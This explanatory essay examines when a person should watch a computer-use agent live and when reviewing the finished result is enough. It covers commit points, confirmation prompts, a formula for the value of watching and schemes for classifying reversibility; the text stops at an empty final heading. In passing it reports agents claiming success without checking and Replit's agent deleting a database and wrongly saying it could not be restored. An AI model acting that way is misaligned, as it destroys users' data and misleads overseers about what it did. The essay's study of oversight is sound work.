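# Irreversible actions and the case for watching an AI agent live instead of reviewing its finished result

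## How a person can check a computer-use agent

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a web browser or desktop on a person's behalf. It reads the screen and then clicks, types and scrolls, or it runs short scripts that do the same work. People use these agents to fill in forms, book appointments, compare prices and sort files. The person can often see the agent's screen, so they can either watch it work or do something else and check the result afterward.

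Designers of these products face the same choice. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) opens with a designer who is building an agent that orders coffee. She cannot decide whether it should keep asking the customer questions, do the whole job and send a summary at the end, or do something in between. One answer is that a person should watch live when a mistake would be permanent, as with a purchase, a sent message or a deletion, and can otherwise wait for the result. Judging that answer requires knowing something about how the agents work and when a person can step in.

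### The working loop

The agent works in a loop. A person types a task, and an ordinary program passes it to the AI model with a list of actions the model may request, such as taking a screenshot, clicking at coordinates or typing text. The model requests an action. The program carries it out on a real or virtual machine and returns the outcome, often as a new screenshot, which the model uses to make its next request. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, its documentation for developers building on Claude models, the loop ends when the model answers without requesting another action or when the limit on rounds is reached.

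The model requests each click, and a separate program carries it out. A developer can make that program pause first so that a person can check the click.

One round of the loop may contain more than one click, though. Claude can return a short sequence in a single reply (click here, type this, take a screenshot), and the program runs the actions in order, stopping only if one fails. The model may get no new view of the screen until the sequence ends. Because one reply may be enough to complete a multistep action, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the sequence. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes the same pattern, in which the program runs every action in the returned list before capturing the screen again. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI also recommends letting the model write code, so that one call can combine several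 actions with loops and conditions. Someone watching the screen may then see a form filled in and submitted without the model checking the page between steps.

Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking, and suggests telling Claude to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after each step. An agent's final message saying it booked a ticket is therefore fairly weak evidence that the booking went through.

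### An errand with three commit points

Suppose a person asks a computer-use agent to buy a non-refundable train ticket for 120 euros, message a colleague the arrival time, and delete an old booking file from the person's computer. An ordinary mistake could spoil any of these steps. The agent might buy a ticket for Wednesday when the person wanted Tuesday, message a different colleague with the same first name, or delete the file for the current booking, whose name differs from the old one's by one digit.

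Most of the agent's actions on this errand, such as searching for trains, opening a contact list and scrolling through a folder, are harmless. But each part of the errand has a commit point, the moment at which an action takes effect outside the agent. The commit points here are the click on Pay, the click on Send and the command that removes the file. The wrong date may sit in the order form for a minute before the click on Pay, and during that minute a person can correct it without consequence. Afterwards, how hard a mistake is to undo depends on the kind of effect. A recycle bin may still hold the file, but nobody can take back a message that a colleague has read.

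A person can correct a wrong date only if they notice it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with nearly the same error, an agent selecting museum tickets for the wrong day, and points out that a person must recognise the error before they can steer the agent away from it. Every check below has to give the person a chance to notice an error and a chance to act on it, but some offer much more of one than the other.

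### The checks in order of time

The first check is plan approval, in which the agent writes out the steps it intends to take and the person edits or accepts them before anything runs. This is a good time to catch a misunderstood request, but it cannot catch mistakes the agent makes later while carrying out the plan, such as clicking the wrong date on a calendar.

The person may have a live view, which streams the agent's screen while it works. The live view covers the time before, during and after the commit points, but the person needs a stop button or takeover to act on what it shows. Takeover means pausing the agent and using its browser or desktop directly. A person who takes over can change Wednesday to Tuesday and hand control back.

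Confirmation means pausing the agent before a chosen action until a person approves or refuses it. The pause belongs just before a commit point, and the person need not have watched anything up to then. The page can change between the approval and the click, so sample code from OpenAI checks the click a second time immediately before performing it.

In finished-result review, the person waits until the agent has stopped, then checks what it produced or changed, such as the ticket in the inbox, the message in the sent folder, or the files that remain. The person may also have a trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, such as action descriptions and screenshots. A trace can hold much of what a watcher would have seen live, and the person can read it at any speed and in any order, but by then the agent has passed the commit points.

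After the agent acts, the person may still be able to deal with the effect. Rollback restores the state before the action, as when the person retrieves a deleted file from the recycle bin. Compensation offsets the effect without restoring the earlier state, for example through a refund or a second message correcting the first. Some services delay an action's effect and let the person cancel it until then. A mail program that holds a message for some seconds after the click on Send in effect moves the commit point to the end of that delay.

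For the ticket with the wrong date, the checks line up like this:

| Check | When it happens | Does the agent wait for the person? | What the person can do about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Before the first action | Yes | Correct it, if the plan already contains the error |
| Live view with takeover | From the first action to the last | No | Change it at any time before the click on Pay |
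| Confirmation | Just before the click on Pay | Yes | Refuse the purchase |
| Cancelling a delayed effect | Between the click and the effect | No | Cancel, if the railway holds orders for a while |
| Finished-result review | After the agent has stopped | No | Discover it |
| Rollback or compensation | After the effect | No | Ask for an exception to the no-refund rule |

### Magentic-UI, a system with most of the checks

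*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft Research that combines most of these checks in one window. A lead model, the Orchestrator, divides a task into steps and assigns each to a specialised agent for the browser, code or files. It can also assign a step to the user, for instance when a website requires proof that the visitor is human.

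The plan appears as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite, add, delete or reorder steps, and nothing runs until the user accepts the plan. The median plan had two steps on three of the four sets of test tasks that Mozannar and colleagues used. A two-step plan for the train errand would show which journey the agent planned to book, but probably not which fare it would choose or which of two similar files it would delete.

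While the agent works, one side of the window shows its actions as text, each announced before the agent performs it, and the other side shows the live browser. Clicking the browser view pauses the agent and gives the user control of the page. In tests in spring 2025, the agent's actions and messages typically came about five seconds apart. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites such as Booking.com, the median run took 114 seconds when the agent succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed. Watching one short web task from start to finish therefore takes about two to four minutes, toward the longer end when the agent fails, which is when a watcher is most needed.

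Magentic-UI's confirmation feature is called action guard. The developers labelled each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file counts as always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling counts as never irreversible and needs no approval. Clicking a button counts as maybe irreversible, because a click can open a menu or spend 120 euros, so a second language model decides whether to ask the user. Its instructions list clicks that submit a form, send an email or make a purchase as cases for approval, and tell it to ask when unsure. On the train errand, these examples cover the payment and the emailed message. It is less clear whether the model would ask about the deletion, because no example mentions deleting a file and the model would have to apply the general criterion about changes that are irreversible or complex to undo. Users who would rather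 not depend on that judgement can require approval for every action, according to *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, Microsoft Research's announcement of the prototype.

When the task is over, the user gets a final answer and can ask the agent follow-up questions or look back at the trace. In the interface Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the system collapses each completed step into a summary, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

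Mozannar and colleagues list six interaction mechanisms (the remaining two are saved plans and running several tasks at once), and none of them undoes an action that has already taken effect. The system runs its browser and code inside isolated containers, which shields the user's machine and accounts. But this doesn't help with the ticket, because a payment made from an isolated browser still reaches the railway.

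Their own example is an employee who books a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the booking link and the pick-up spot in the plan, takes over the browser to choose a different seat, enters the payment details and approves the booking, then reviews the agent's actions to verify it. The employee has to return to the screen to enter the payment details, just before the commit point, even if no one was watching until then.

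Other systems offer similar controls. In an OpenAI demonstration, an agent fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. During the run, the person can watch, take control, hand control back or stop the agent. Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* presents a successor to Magentic-UI that keeps the live browser, user takeover and approval at "critical points" such as payments and logins. It plans each step as it goes, so a person presumably has less to approve at the outset and relies more on the later checks.

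### Approving and observing

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a decision for developers, separate from the agent's capability. The five roles, from most to least involved, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

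At level four, the agent contacts an approver only when it cannot continue alone, for example because it has reached a dead end, needs a password, or is about to take a consequential action that requires a signature. At level five, an observer can read the activity logs but cannot steer the agent. Their only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

A person watching Magentic-UI's live view is partly a collaborator and partly an observer. They can take over at any time, like the collaborator at level two, but while they watch without touching the mouse, they are doing what an observer does.

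Requiring approval differs in practice from observation when the person does nothing. If the person steps away during a ticket booking, an agent that needs confirmation waits at the payment page for an answer, and the worst outcome is a late booking. An agent that is only being observed goes ahead and pays, and the person comes back to a ticket for the wrong day. Waiting by default is a large advantage, but only if the approver reads the request. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep disengaged users from approving whatever appears, and how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential.

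Magentic-UI lets a person watch the agent live, but Microsoft Research writes that "humans should not have to constantly watch the agent" and that ideally the agent would know when to ask for help. Does anyone need to watch an agent that stops before making a payment, sending a message or deleting something, and keeps a trace of everything else?

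## The argument for watching only what cannot be undone

Someone who watches a computer-use agent for ten minutes spends ten minutes, whether or not the agent makes a mistake. One argument would save that attention for irreversible actions, meaning actions whose effect neither rollback nor compensation can repair at an acceptable cost. It has four premises:

1. A mistake that the person can undo costs little more if they find it at the end than if they find it at once.
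2. Someone has to stop an irreversible mistake before its commit point.
3. A person watching live can stop it there.
4. A person reviewing the finished result cannot.

So live watching is worth its cost only for irreversible actions.

If this is right, people can skip most of the watching. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million actions that agents had requested through the company's developer interface and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But nearly half of all the actions came from software engineering, and other work can be very different. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis had agents handle refunds, recalls and damage reports in a simulated online shop, where the average run reached 17 actions that the paper classes as irreversible.

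### Who makes the argument

Parts of the argument are common in published guidance but usually lead to a different conclusion. ATXP's *What Happens If My AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*, a vendor's blog post, states the first premise almost word for word: "reversible mistakes are cheap to recover from". It then advises adding confirmation steps before irreversible actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells developers to let low-risk, reversible actions run on their own and require explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for real-time intervention where an agent acts irreversibly, but the mechanisms it lists are confirmation prompts, undo functions and adjustable limits on automation, none of which require anyone to watch a screen.

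*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI report by Madhulika Srikumar and twelve co-authors, gives a fuller version of this argument. It argues that the need to detect failures in real time depends on an action's stakes, its reversibility and the agent's affordances (what its design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions). Its examples of irreversible actions are payments, deletions and sent communications, the same three as in the train errand. But the real-time detection it describes is automated monitoring that halts the agent or calls in a person. And because reversibility is only one of its three factors, a reversible action with high stakes could still call for monitoring.

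Watch mode in Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, is probably the product feature closest to this argument. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, and paused if the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode depended on the site rather than the action, so a user had to be present even when the agent was only searching an inbox. By contrast, in GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator*, a transcript of OpenAI's launch demonstration, one presenter says that the user could have been doing something else during a restaurant booking, because the agent would come back with a question. Another calls the booking "sort of irreversible" and then concedes that one can cancel a reservation.

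There is a fairly serious objection to the first premise, that reversible work can wait for a final check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents during execution in general, because reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch errors.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is most plausible when a mistake has no further effects before someone finds it. If the agent saves a document in the wrong folder, moving it takes ten seconds now and ten seconds in an hour. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives the premise some support. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which a user could reverse within a few minutes. This shows that many mistakes are quick to fix, but not that they are as quick to fix late as early, since OpenAI did not vary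 when the errors were discovered.

Mistakes that are easy to undo at once but hard to undo later would refute the premise. The agent may build on its own error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, where an agent keeps a wrong state and reuses it, from a cascade, where one error influences several later events. An agent that misreads the arrival time might put the wrong time in the message to the colleague, a calendar entry and a taxi booking, leaving the person with three things to fix. The agent may also do a lot of useless work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends asking for human input partly so that an agent doesn't spend substantial effort on a misaligned path, even if every step is harmless.

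A mistake found late can also do more harm because of other people or because a date has passed. OpenAI describes the 5 remaining errors in its test as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and one of them was a medication reminder with the wrong date. Anyone can correct a reminder in seconds, but once the day for taking the medicine has passed, the correction can't undo the missed dose. So whether a mistake is reversible can depend on when somebody finds it, contrary to the first premise.

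The second premise is close to true by definition. If an effect can't be repaired with an acceptable amount of money or effort, the only option is to prevent it. "Has to" is too strong for small losses, such as a three-euro purchase. In practice, the premise is most likely to fail because someone has misclassified an action. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database in July 2025 and told him it couldn't be restored, but Replit's checkpoints restored it.

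The third premise is strongest for an error like the wrong date in the order form, because the person knows which day they want and has a minute to notice the mistake. Evidence that attentive watchers had time to act and still let errors through would weaken it.

Canale and Soulis measured something close to this, with AI supervisors instead of people. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor saw the run so far and the pending action, and it could replace one action per run. To score a replacement, they restored the earlier state and let the agent continue five times from the new action and five times from the original. They subtracted the second success rate from the first to exclude recoveries that would have happened anyway. On 62 runs heading for failure, each of the five supervisors stepped in on at least 59, but they raised the success rate by only 30.6 to 45.5 percentage points.

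The agent in that experiment waited for each verdict, but an agent watched live doesn't wait, so the person watching may not react in time. But a person who only wants to prevent a wrong purchase has an easier job than a supervisor who must supply one replacement action that makes the whole task succeed.

In a neighbouring field, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, while their detection of defects varied widely. Their difficulty was in recognising the error, which would affect a final review as much as a live one. This also weakens the first premise, because a reversible mistake that nobody finds at the end never gets undone.

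The fourth premise follows from the order of events. When an agent asks only after it has committed an irreversible action, "the interaction is notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). But developers can change that order. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, dry runs and staged execution where the task permits. If the agent leaves the message to the colleague in the drafts folder, the person reviewing the finished result can still prevent the mistake, because the message hasn't been sent.

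A late review can have an advantage because the reviewer may already know that something went wrong. Canale and Soulis also gave four of their supervisor models the complete failed runs, told them that the runs had failed and asked for one correction. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points on this task and 30.6 as a live supervisor on the same runs. The other three models showed no significant difference. A late diagnosis is little help once an agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, but if the agent can redo the work, it may be better to diagnose the failure afterwards.

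### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The argument concludes that watching is worthwhile only when an action is irreversible. Its four premises, if true, support that conclusion. They do not show that a person should watch every irreversible action, or that watching is the only remedy for permanent mistakes, though both are easy to assume.

A single kind of reversible mistake that is worth watching for would refute the necessity claim. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, suggest some candidates. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Another 5% were to change the requirements. None of the common reasons involved preventing a permanent effect. These people evidently benefited from being present, though an interruption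 doesn't prove that the watching before it was worth the time, and Claude classified the reasons.

The sufficiency claim fails for the simpler reason that the premises leave out how likely the mistake is, how large the loss would be and how much time and effort watching takes. A person could accept all four premises and still sensibly decline to spend ten minutes watching an agent make a cheap purchase.

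The third premise is that a watcher can stop the mistake, but something else might be able to stop it too. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If an approval prompt stops the same wrong purchase with a few seconds of attention, then a ten-minute watch should be compared with the prompt, because comparing it with doing nothing overstates its benefit. The necessity claim, that watching is worthwhile only for irreversible actions, could be true even if watching is never worthwhile.

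### Putting a price on watching

The missing quantities fit into a short formula:

V = p × s × (H − h) − A

V is the value of watching, p is the chance that the agent makes the mistake, and s is the chance that the watcher stops it. H is the loss if the person finds the mistake at the end, h is the loss if the watcher stops it, and A is the cost of the watcher's time. The first part of the formula is the loss that watching prevents on average.

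For the 120-euro train ticket, assume that the agent picks the wrong date 2% of the time and that a watcher catches half of these errors. Catching one costs nothing, so h is zero. The run takes ten minutes, and the person values their time at 30 euros an hour.

The benefit of watching is 0.02 × 0.5 × 120 = 1.20 euros and the attention costs 5 euros, so watching loses 3.80 euros on average, even though the ticket is non-refundable. With these figures, watching would break even at a loss of 500 euros, since 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to justify watching. For a 20,000-euro transfer to the wrong account, the benefit would be 200 euros, far more than the 5 euros that ten minutes of attention costs.

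A refundable ticket shows why the necessity claim is still attractive. If cancelling the wrong ticket takes five minutes, H is 2.50 euros and the benefit of watching is 2.5 cents.

The break-even loss is A divided by p × s (when h is zero), so it moves a lot with figures that nobody knows precisely. With A held at 5 euros, it comes out as follows:

| Chance of the mistake (p) | Watcher stops 25% | Watcher stops 50% | Watcher stops 90% |
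|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 1,111 euros |
| 2% | 1,000 euros | 500 euros | 278 euros |
| 5% | 400 euros | 200 euros | 111 euros |
| 10% | 200 euros | 100 euros | 56 euros |

At a 5% chance of error, watching the 120-euro purchase is worthwhile only if the watcher is very good, while at 10% a middling watcher is enough. OpenAI's early test found 5 errors that were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe in 100 prompts. That rate would correspond to the third row, but the test used a January 2025 model without its safeguards, on a mixture of tasks. A more reliable agent belongs further up the table, where watching is harder to justify. If the scores of the supervisors that Canale and Soulis tested are taken as rough estimates of a watcher's success rate, s would fall between the first two columns.

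The cost of the watcher's time matters just as much. In the 2025 tests of Magentic-UI, a short web task took about two to four minutes, which costs 1 to 2 euros at 30 euros an hour. At that rate, watching the ticket purchase would come close to breaking even. Someone who is idly waiting for the result anyway might put the cost lower. But most people use an agent so they can do something else in the meantime, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the cost of oversight can undermine the value of an autonomous agent.

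Published models include the same kind of trade-off but score it differently. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns a larger penalty to a decision that goes to a person than to one the agent makes alone, and adds a penalty for errors. Letting the agent decide more often reduces the penalty for involving people but risks more errors. Canale and Soulis deduct 5 points from their supervisors for each intervention and nothing for looking. A human watcher is in nearly the opposite position, because looking takes ten minutes and pressing the stop button takes a second.

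The formula can understate the value of watching because it covers only one mistake, while a person watching live may catch several kinds. Catching the misdirected message, the wrongly deleted file and any reversible mistakes along the way would each add a benefit, but the cost of the ten minutes is counted only once. Ten benefits of 60 cents each would together cover a cost of 5 euros. This is probably the most direct way the necessity claim could fail.

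But a watcher who stops a correct purchase wastes time and may lose the seat. The AI supervisors raised false alarms in 1 to 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed, though these interruptions did almost no harm in that simulated shop.

The formula also treats s as fixed, but a watcher's alertness surely depends on how long they have been watching. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a finite budget. Every approval request uses some of it, even for routine actions, and reviewers who run out begin to approve everything. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives the same warning about sending every action to a reviewer. Both concern approvals rather than live watching, but if watching tires people in a similar way, an hour of watching harmless scrolling makes them less likely to catch the wrong date later. That would be a better reason to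 concentrate on irreversible actions than saving the watcher's time.

### Why an irreversible choice justifies waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, gave a more general account of why permanence matters. They analysed decisions such as whether to develop land whose value in its natural state is uncertain. An owner who develops now cannot reverse the decision if they later learn that the land was worth more undeveloped. Waiting keeps both options open, and a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out the value of this flexibility.

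Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines this quasi-option value as the value of postponing when one expects to learn something, minus the value of postponing when one does not. For a purchase with an uncertain net benefit B, and nothing gained or lost by not buying, it is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0)

where E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the person learns B and then decides. In the second they must decide on the average.

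Suppose the train journey is worth 150 euros to the traveller, so the right ticket brings a net benefit of 30 euros and a ticket for the wrong day loses the full 120. With a 2% chance of the wrong day, buying without checking the date is worth 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 120 = 27 euros on average. Checking first, and refusing the ticket if the date is wrong, is worth 0.98 × 30 = 29.40 euros. The difference of 2.40 euros is the value of being able to learn before committing, and it equals p × H, the benefit of a watcher who catches every error. A watcher who catches half the errors provides half that benefit, the same 1.20 euros as before.

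Waiting for the check can be the better choice even though buying blind has a positive expected value here. But Traeger points out that the value of learning can be positive and still too small to justify postponing, just as 1.20 euros was too little to pay for ten minutes.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains that waiting is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If the ticket is refundable, the traveller can buy it now and learn about the date afterwards at almost no loss. This is the argument's first premise in economic terms.

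The analogy with watching is loose. In Arrow and Fisher's setting, as Fisher and Hanemann note in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), information arrives with time whatever the landowner decides, so the landowner only has to wait. With a computer-use agent, waiting is not enough, because someone has to check the date in the order form before the agent clicks Pay. A live view lets someone see the date but doesn't delay the click. Option value is therefore a good reason to delay an irreversible action until someone has checked it, but a much weaker reason to watch an agent that will not wait.

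## What makes an action irreversible

The harder an action is to undo, the more reason there is to have someone check it first. Classical planning is the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions from formal descriptions of their effects. In this field, an action is reversible if later actions can restore the state that existed before it. By this yes-or-no test, buying a ticket with a one-euro cancellation fee is as irreversible as posting a password in public, because cancelling doesn't bring back the euro.

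*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each action between 0 and 1 instead. POLAR is a gate that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, using a human-written list of how an agent could reverse each tool's effects. A tool with an exact inverse scores up to 1. If the inverse works only under a certain condition, the score drops to 0 when that condition fails. If the only remedy loses something, such as a cancellation fee, the score falls with the loss, so a loss weight of 0.1 leaves at most 0.9. Tools that use something up for good or have effects outside the system score 0. A sequence scores the same as its lowest-scoring step, so a single non-refundable ticket brings a whole errand to 0.

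These numbers are less exact than they look, because a person chooses the weights by judgement and POLAR never runs the reversal to see whether it works. But unlike the yes-or-no test, the conditional tier accounts for the fact that a reversible action can become irreversible within hours.

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar view through workshops with 12 specialists in AI safety, language models and user interfaces. It began with three categories of phone action: those a user can undo at once, those that take several steps to undo, and those a user cannot undo without outside help. The specialists agreed that this was too simple. Some messaging apps, for example, let the sender retract a message for only two minutes. An order is easy to cancel before the shop ships it, but afterwards the buyer has to send the goods back. The revised scheme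 also records separately what remains after a reversal, such as an editing history or a confirmation email.

### Five classes and three conditions

A product can't weigh all of this before each action. The preprint *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes. The last column applies them to everyday errands.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Looking up train times |
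| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Retrieving a private file from the recycle bin |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded and knowable cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Cancelling a ticket for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or effort without a clear limit | Asking the IT department to find a file in its backups |
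| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Having told a stranger the person's home address |

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a tool that the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes describe a call that succeeds as requested. That covers the traveller's problem, since the purchase for Wednesday succeeds even though the agent asked for the wrong day.

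For exact restoration, the standard for R1, Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions:

- A version history or a copy made beforehand holds the complete earlier state.
- Whoever acted already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An action can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. For example, a user may have a complete log of old account settings but lack permission to restore them, and having the log does not undo any access someone has already gained through the new settings.

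Authority to undo an action is a particular difficulty for computer-use agents, because most of what they change belongs to other companies' software. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an agent interface that labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. They note that its checkpoints record the task but can't roll back the applications in which the agent worked. Before rolling back to a checkpoint, the interface shows which completed steps it would restore or replay and flags effects that it can't compensate for automatically.

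The condition about outsiders is the hardest to meet because it concerns what other people know, and restoring a document from a backup doesn't erase what its readers remember.

### Is a sent email irreversible?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, came to reversibility through a different problem, a person who changes their instructions while an agent is already at work. They use four classes:

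- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the outside world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file that it can delete.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the new instructions.
- Irreversible actions have no compensation, or none at a cost that isn't prohibitive.

The four classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4, and R3 has no counterpart. Zhai and colleagues would class an action that takes days of somebody's time to recover from as either compensable or irreversible, depending on how much effort counts as prohibitive.

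The paper concludes that an agent can adapt to new instructions only as far as its earlier actions can be reversed. If the agent has already taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating for it. If the action was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the instructions at all. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is closer to a restatement than a discovery, but it is useful in practice. A smarter agent doesn't reduce that cost after the fact, but a better tool can, such as a booking system with a cancellation function.

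The two schemes classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues give it as an example of a compensable action, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi classify deliberately delivering content to an outsider as R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

Both positions are reasonable, but they fit different mistakes. Suppose the agent tells a colleague that the train arrives at 14:10 when it arrives at 15:10. A second message fixes nearly everything if the colleague reads it before leaving for the station. Now suppose the agent attaches the person's payslip. The agent can apologise in a second message, but the colleague has seen the salary, so this mistake is irreversible even though the agent clicked Send in both cases.

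The definition of a compensable action allows for this because it depends on what the person would accept. "Send an email" therefore has no fixed class, but Zhai and colleagues' benchmark assigns one to every tool. In its event-planning scenario, sending a proposal or an invitation is compensable and making a payment is irreversible. The tools were simulated, so there were no real recipients to be misled by the first version of a proposal or real vendors to agree to return a deposit.

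### Hard cases

A refundable ticket for the wrong day is not fully reversible and belongs in R2, because the refund returns the money but doesn't guarantee a seat on the right train at the original price. The refund may also have a deadline. A traveller who reviews the agent's work the same evening can cancel, but one who reviews it after the train has left may be no better off than if the ticket had been non-refundable.

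Messages have much shorter deadlines. If the sender retracts a message within two minutes and the colleague hasn't looked at it, the retraction arguably meets all three conditions for exact restoration. Once the colleague has read the message, or even just the preview on a locked phone, retracting it removes the text, but the colleague still knows what they read. Waghmare and Sufi would label both cases R4. This is sensible when an agent needs the label before sending, because it can't know when the recipient will look, but it overstates the damage from a message that is retracted in time.

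Whether a deleted file can be recovered depends largely on how the agent deleted it. Dragging a private file to the recycle bin is R1 for as long as the bin keeps it. A script that deletes the same file may bypass the bin, and then the loss is permanent unless there is another copy. If that copy is in a backup that only an administrator can open, the deletion is R3. Restoring an old version of a shared file can also erase what a colleague has written since, as Waghmare and Sufi confirmed in their file experiments.

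The author of a public post can usually delete it, and may have kept the earlier version of the page. The author then has both the record and the authority needed to undo the change, but the post is still R4 because somebody may have read or copied it. Even if the author takes it down after ten seconds, they can rarely tell whether anyone did.

Disclosures through forms are easier to miss. Suppose an agent looks for cheaper car insurance and enters the person's birth date, address and phone number on a comparison site. The person can withdraw the request for a quote, but the company still has the data and may have passed it on. Waghmare and Sufi let an organisation lower an action's class if, for example, it has arranged a backup, but they never allow this for a disclosure. If the site stores each field as the agent types it, the commit point comes before the agent clicks Submit, and nothing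 on the screen marks it.

Waghmare and Sufi's treatment of notifications is less convincing. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails everyone invited, Waghmare and Sufi treat the emails as incidental and classify the change by how easily the agent can move the meeting back. But the invited colleagues have still received a message, and some may have rearranged their day. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that distinguishing intended disclosure from incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

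The phrase "at an acceptable cost" matters in the definition of an irreversible action because the same refund work can be worthwhile for one payment and not for another. Suppose getting the money back takes two working days of forms and phone calls. At 30 euros an hour, those 16 hours cost 480 euros. Spending that much to recover a 120-euro ticket isn't worth it, so the purchase is irreversible for practical purposes. It would be worth spending 480 euros to recover 20,000 euros transferred to the wrong account.

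The comparison fits into the price of watching. There, H stood for the loss if the person finds the mistake at the end. Let L be the loss if nobody repairs the mistake, c the cost of attempting a repair and q the chance that the attempt succeeds. If a successful repair leaves no further damage,

H = min(L, c + (1 − q) × L)

For the ticket with a certain but laborious refund, H is the smaller of 120 and 480, so 120 euros. For the transfer, it is the smaller of 20,000 and 480, so 480 euros. If a ticket is non-refundable but the railway grants one in five requests for an exception, and writing the request takes 15 minutes, H is 7.50 + 0.8 × 120 = 103.50 euros, slightly less than the full loss of 120 euros. H is small when repair is easy and reliable. At the other extreme, an action is irreversible when no repair is worth attempting, and H equals L.

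### Closing a browser tab

Waghmare and Sufi also ran an experiment on closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft, which few people would think of as irreversible. They built a web page with five kinds of text editor and entered two short drafts in each, one in plain characters and one with special characters. Then they closed the tab and tried to get the text back by opening the address again or using the browser's function for reopening a closed tab. They tested Chromium (the open-source basis of Google Chrome), Firefox and Safari, and repeated every trial once.

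| Editor | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box that saves for the session only | Empty | Full draft | Empty |
| Text box that saves every change on the computer | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Text box that saves only the first edit | First edit | Full draft | First edit |
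| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

So closing the tab may be harmless or may destroy the draft. In Firefox, the outcome depended on whether the page used a plain text box or an editor with formatting, which look similar to the person writing in them. It also depended on how the person returned to the page. Someone who retyped the address would have lost an unsaved draft that reopening the closed tab could have recovered.

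The experiment doesn't show that Safari is worse at recovery in general, because Waghmare and Sufi operated Safari through its normal desktop interface and the other two browsers through automation software, with different profiles and settings. They also didn't test websites that save drafts on their own servers, as many email services do. But one reliable difference between rows is enough to show that an action's name doesn't determine its class, and the table has several. Their list of tools puts closing a tab in R3, which is too strict for some cells in the table and too lenient for others.

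When Waghmare and Sufi used an isolated browser profile in Chromium and Firefox to look for the drafts, even the text box that saved every change was empty. This probably matters more for agents than for people, because an agent working in a temporary browser that its operator discards after the task could lose drafts that an ordinary user would find again the next day.

### How common irreversible actions are

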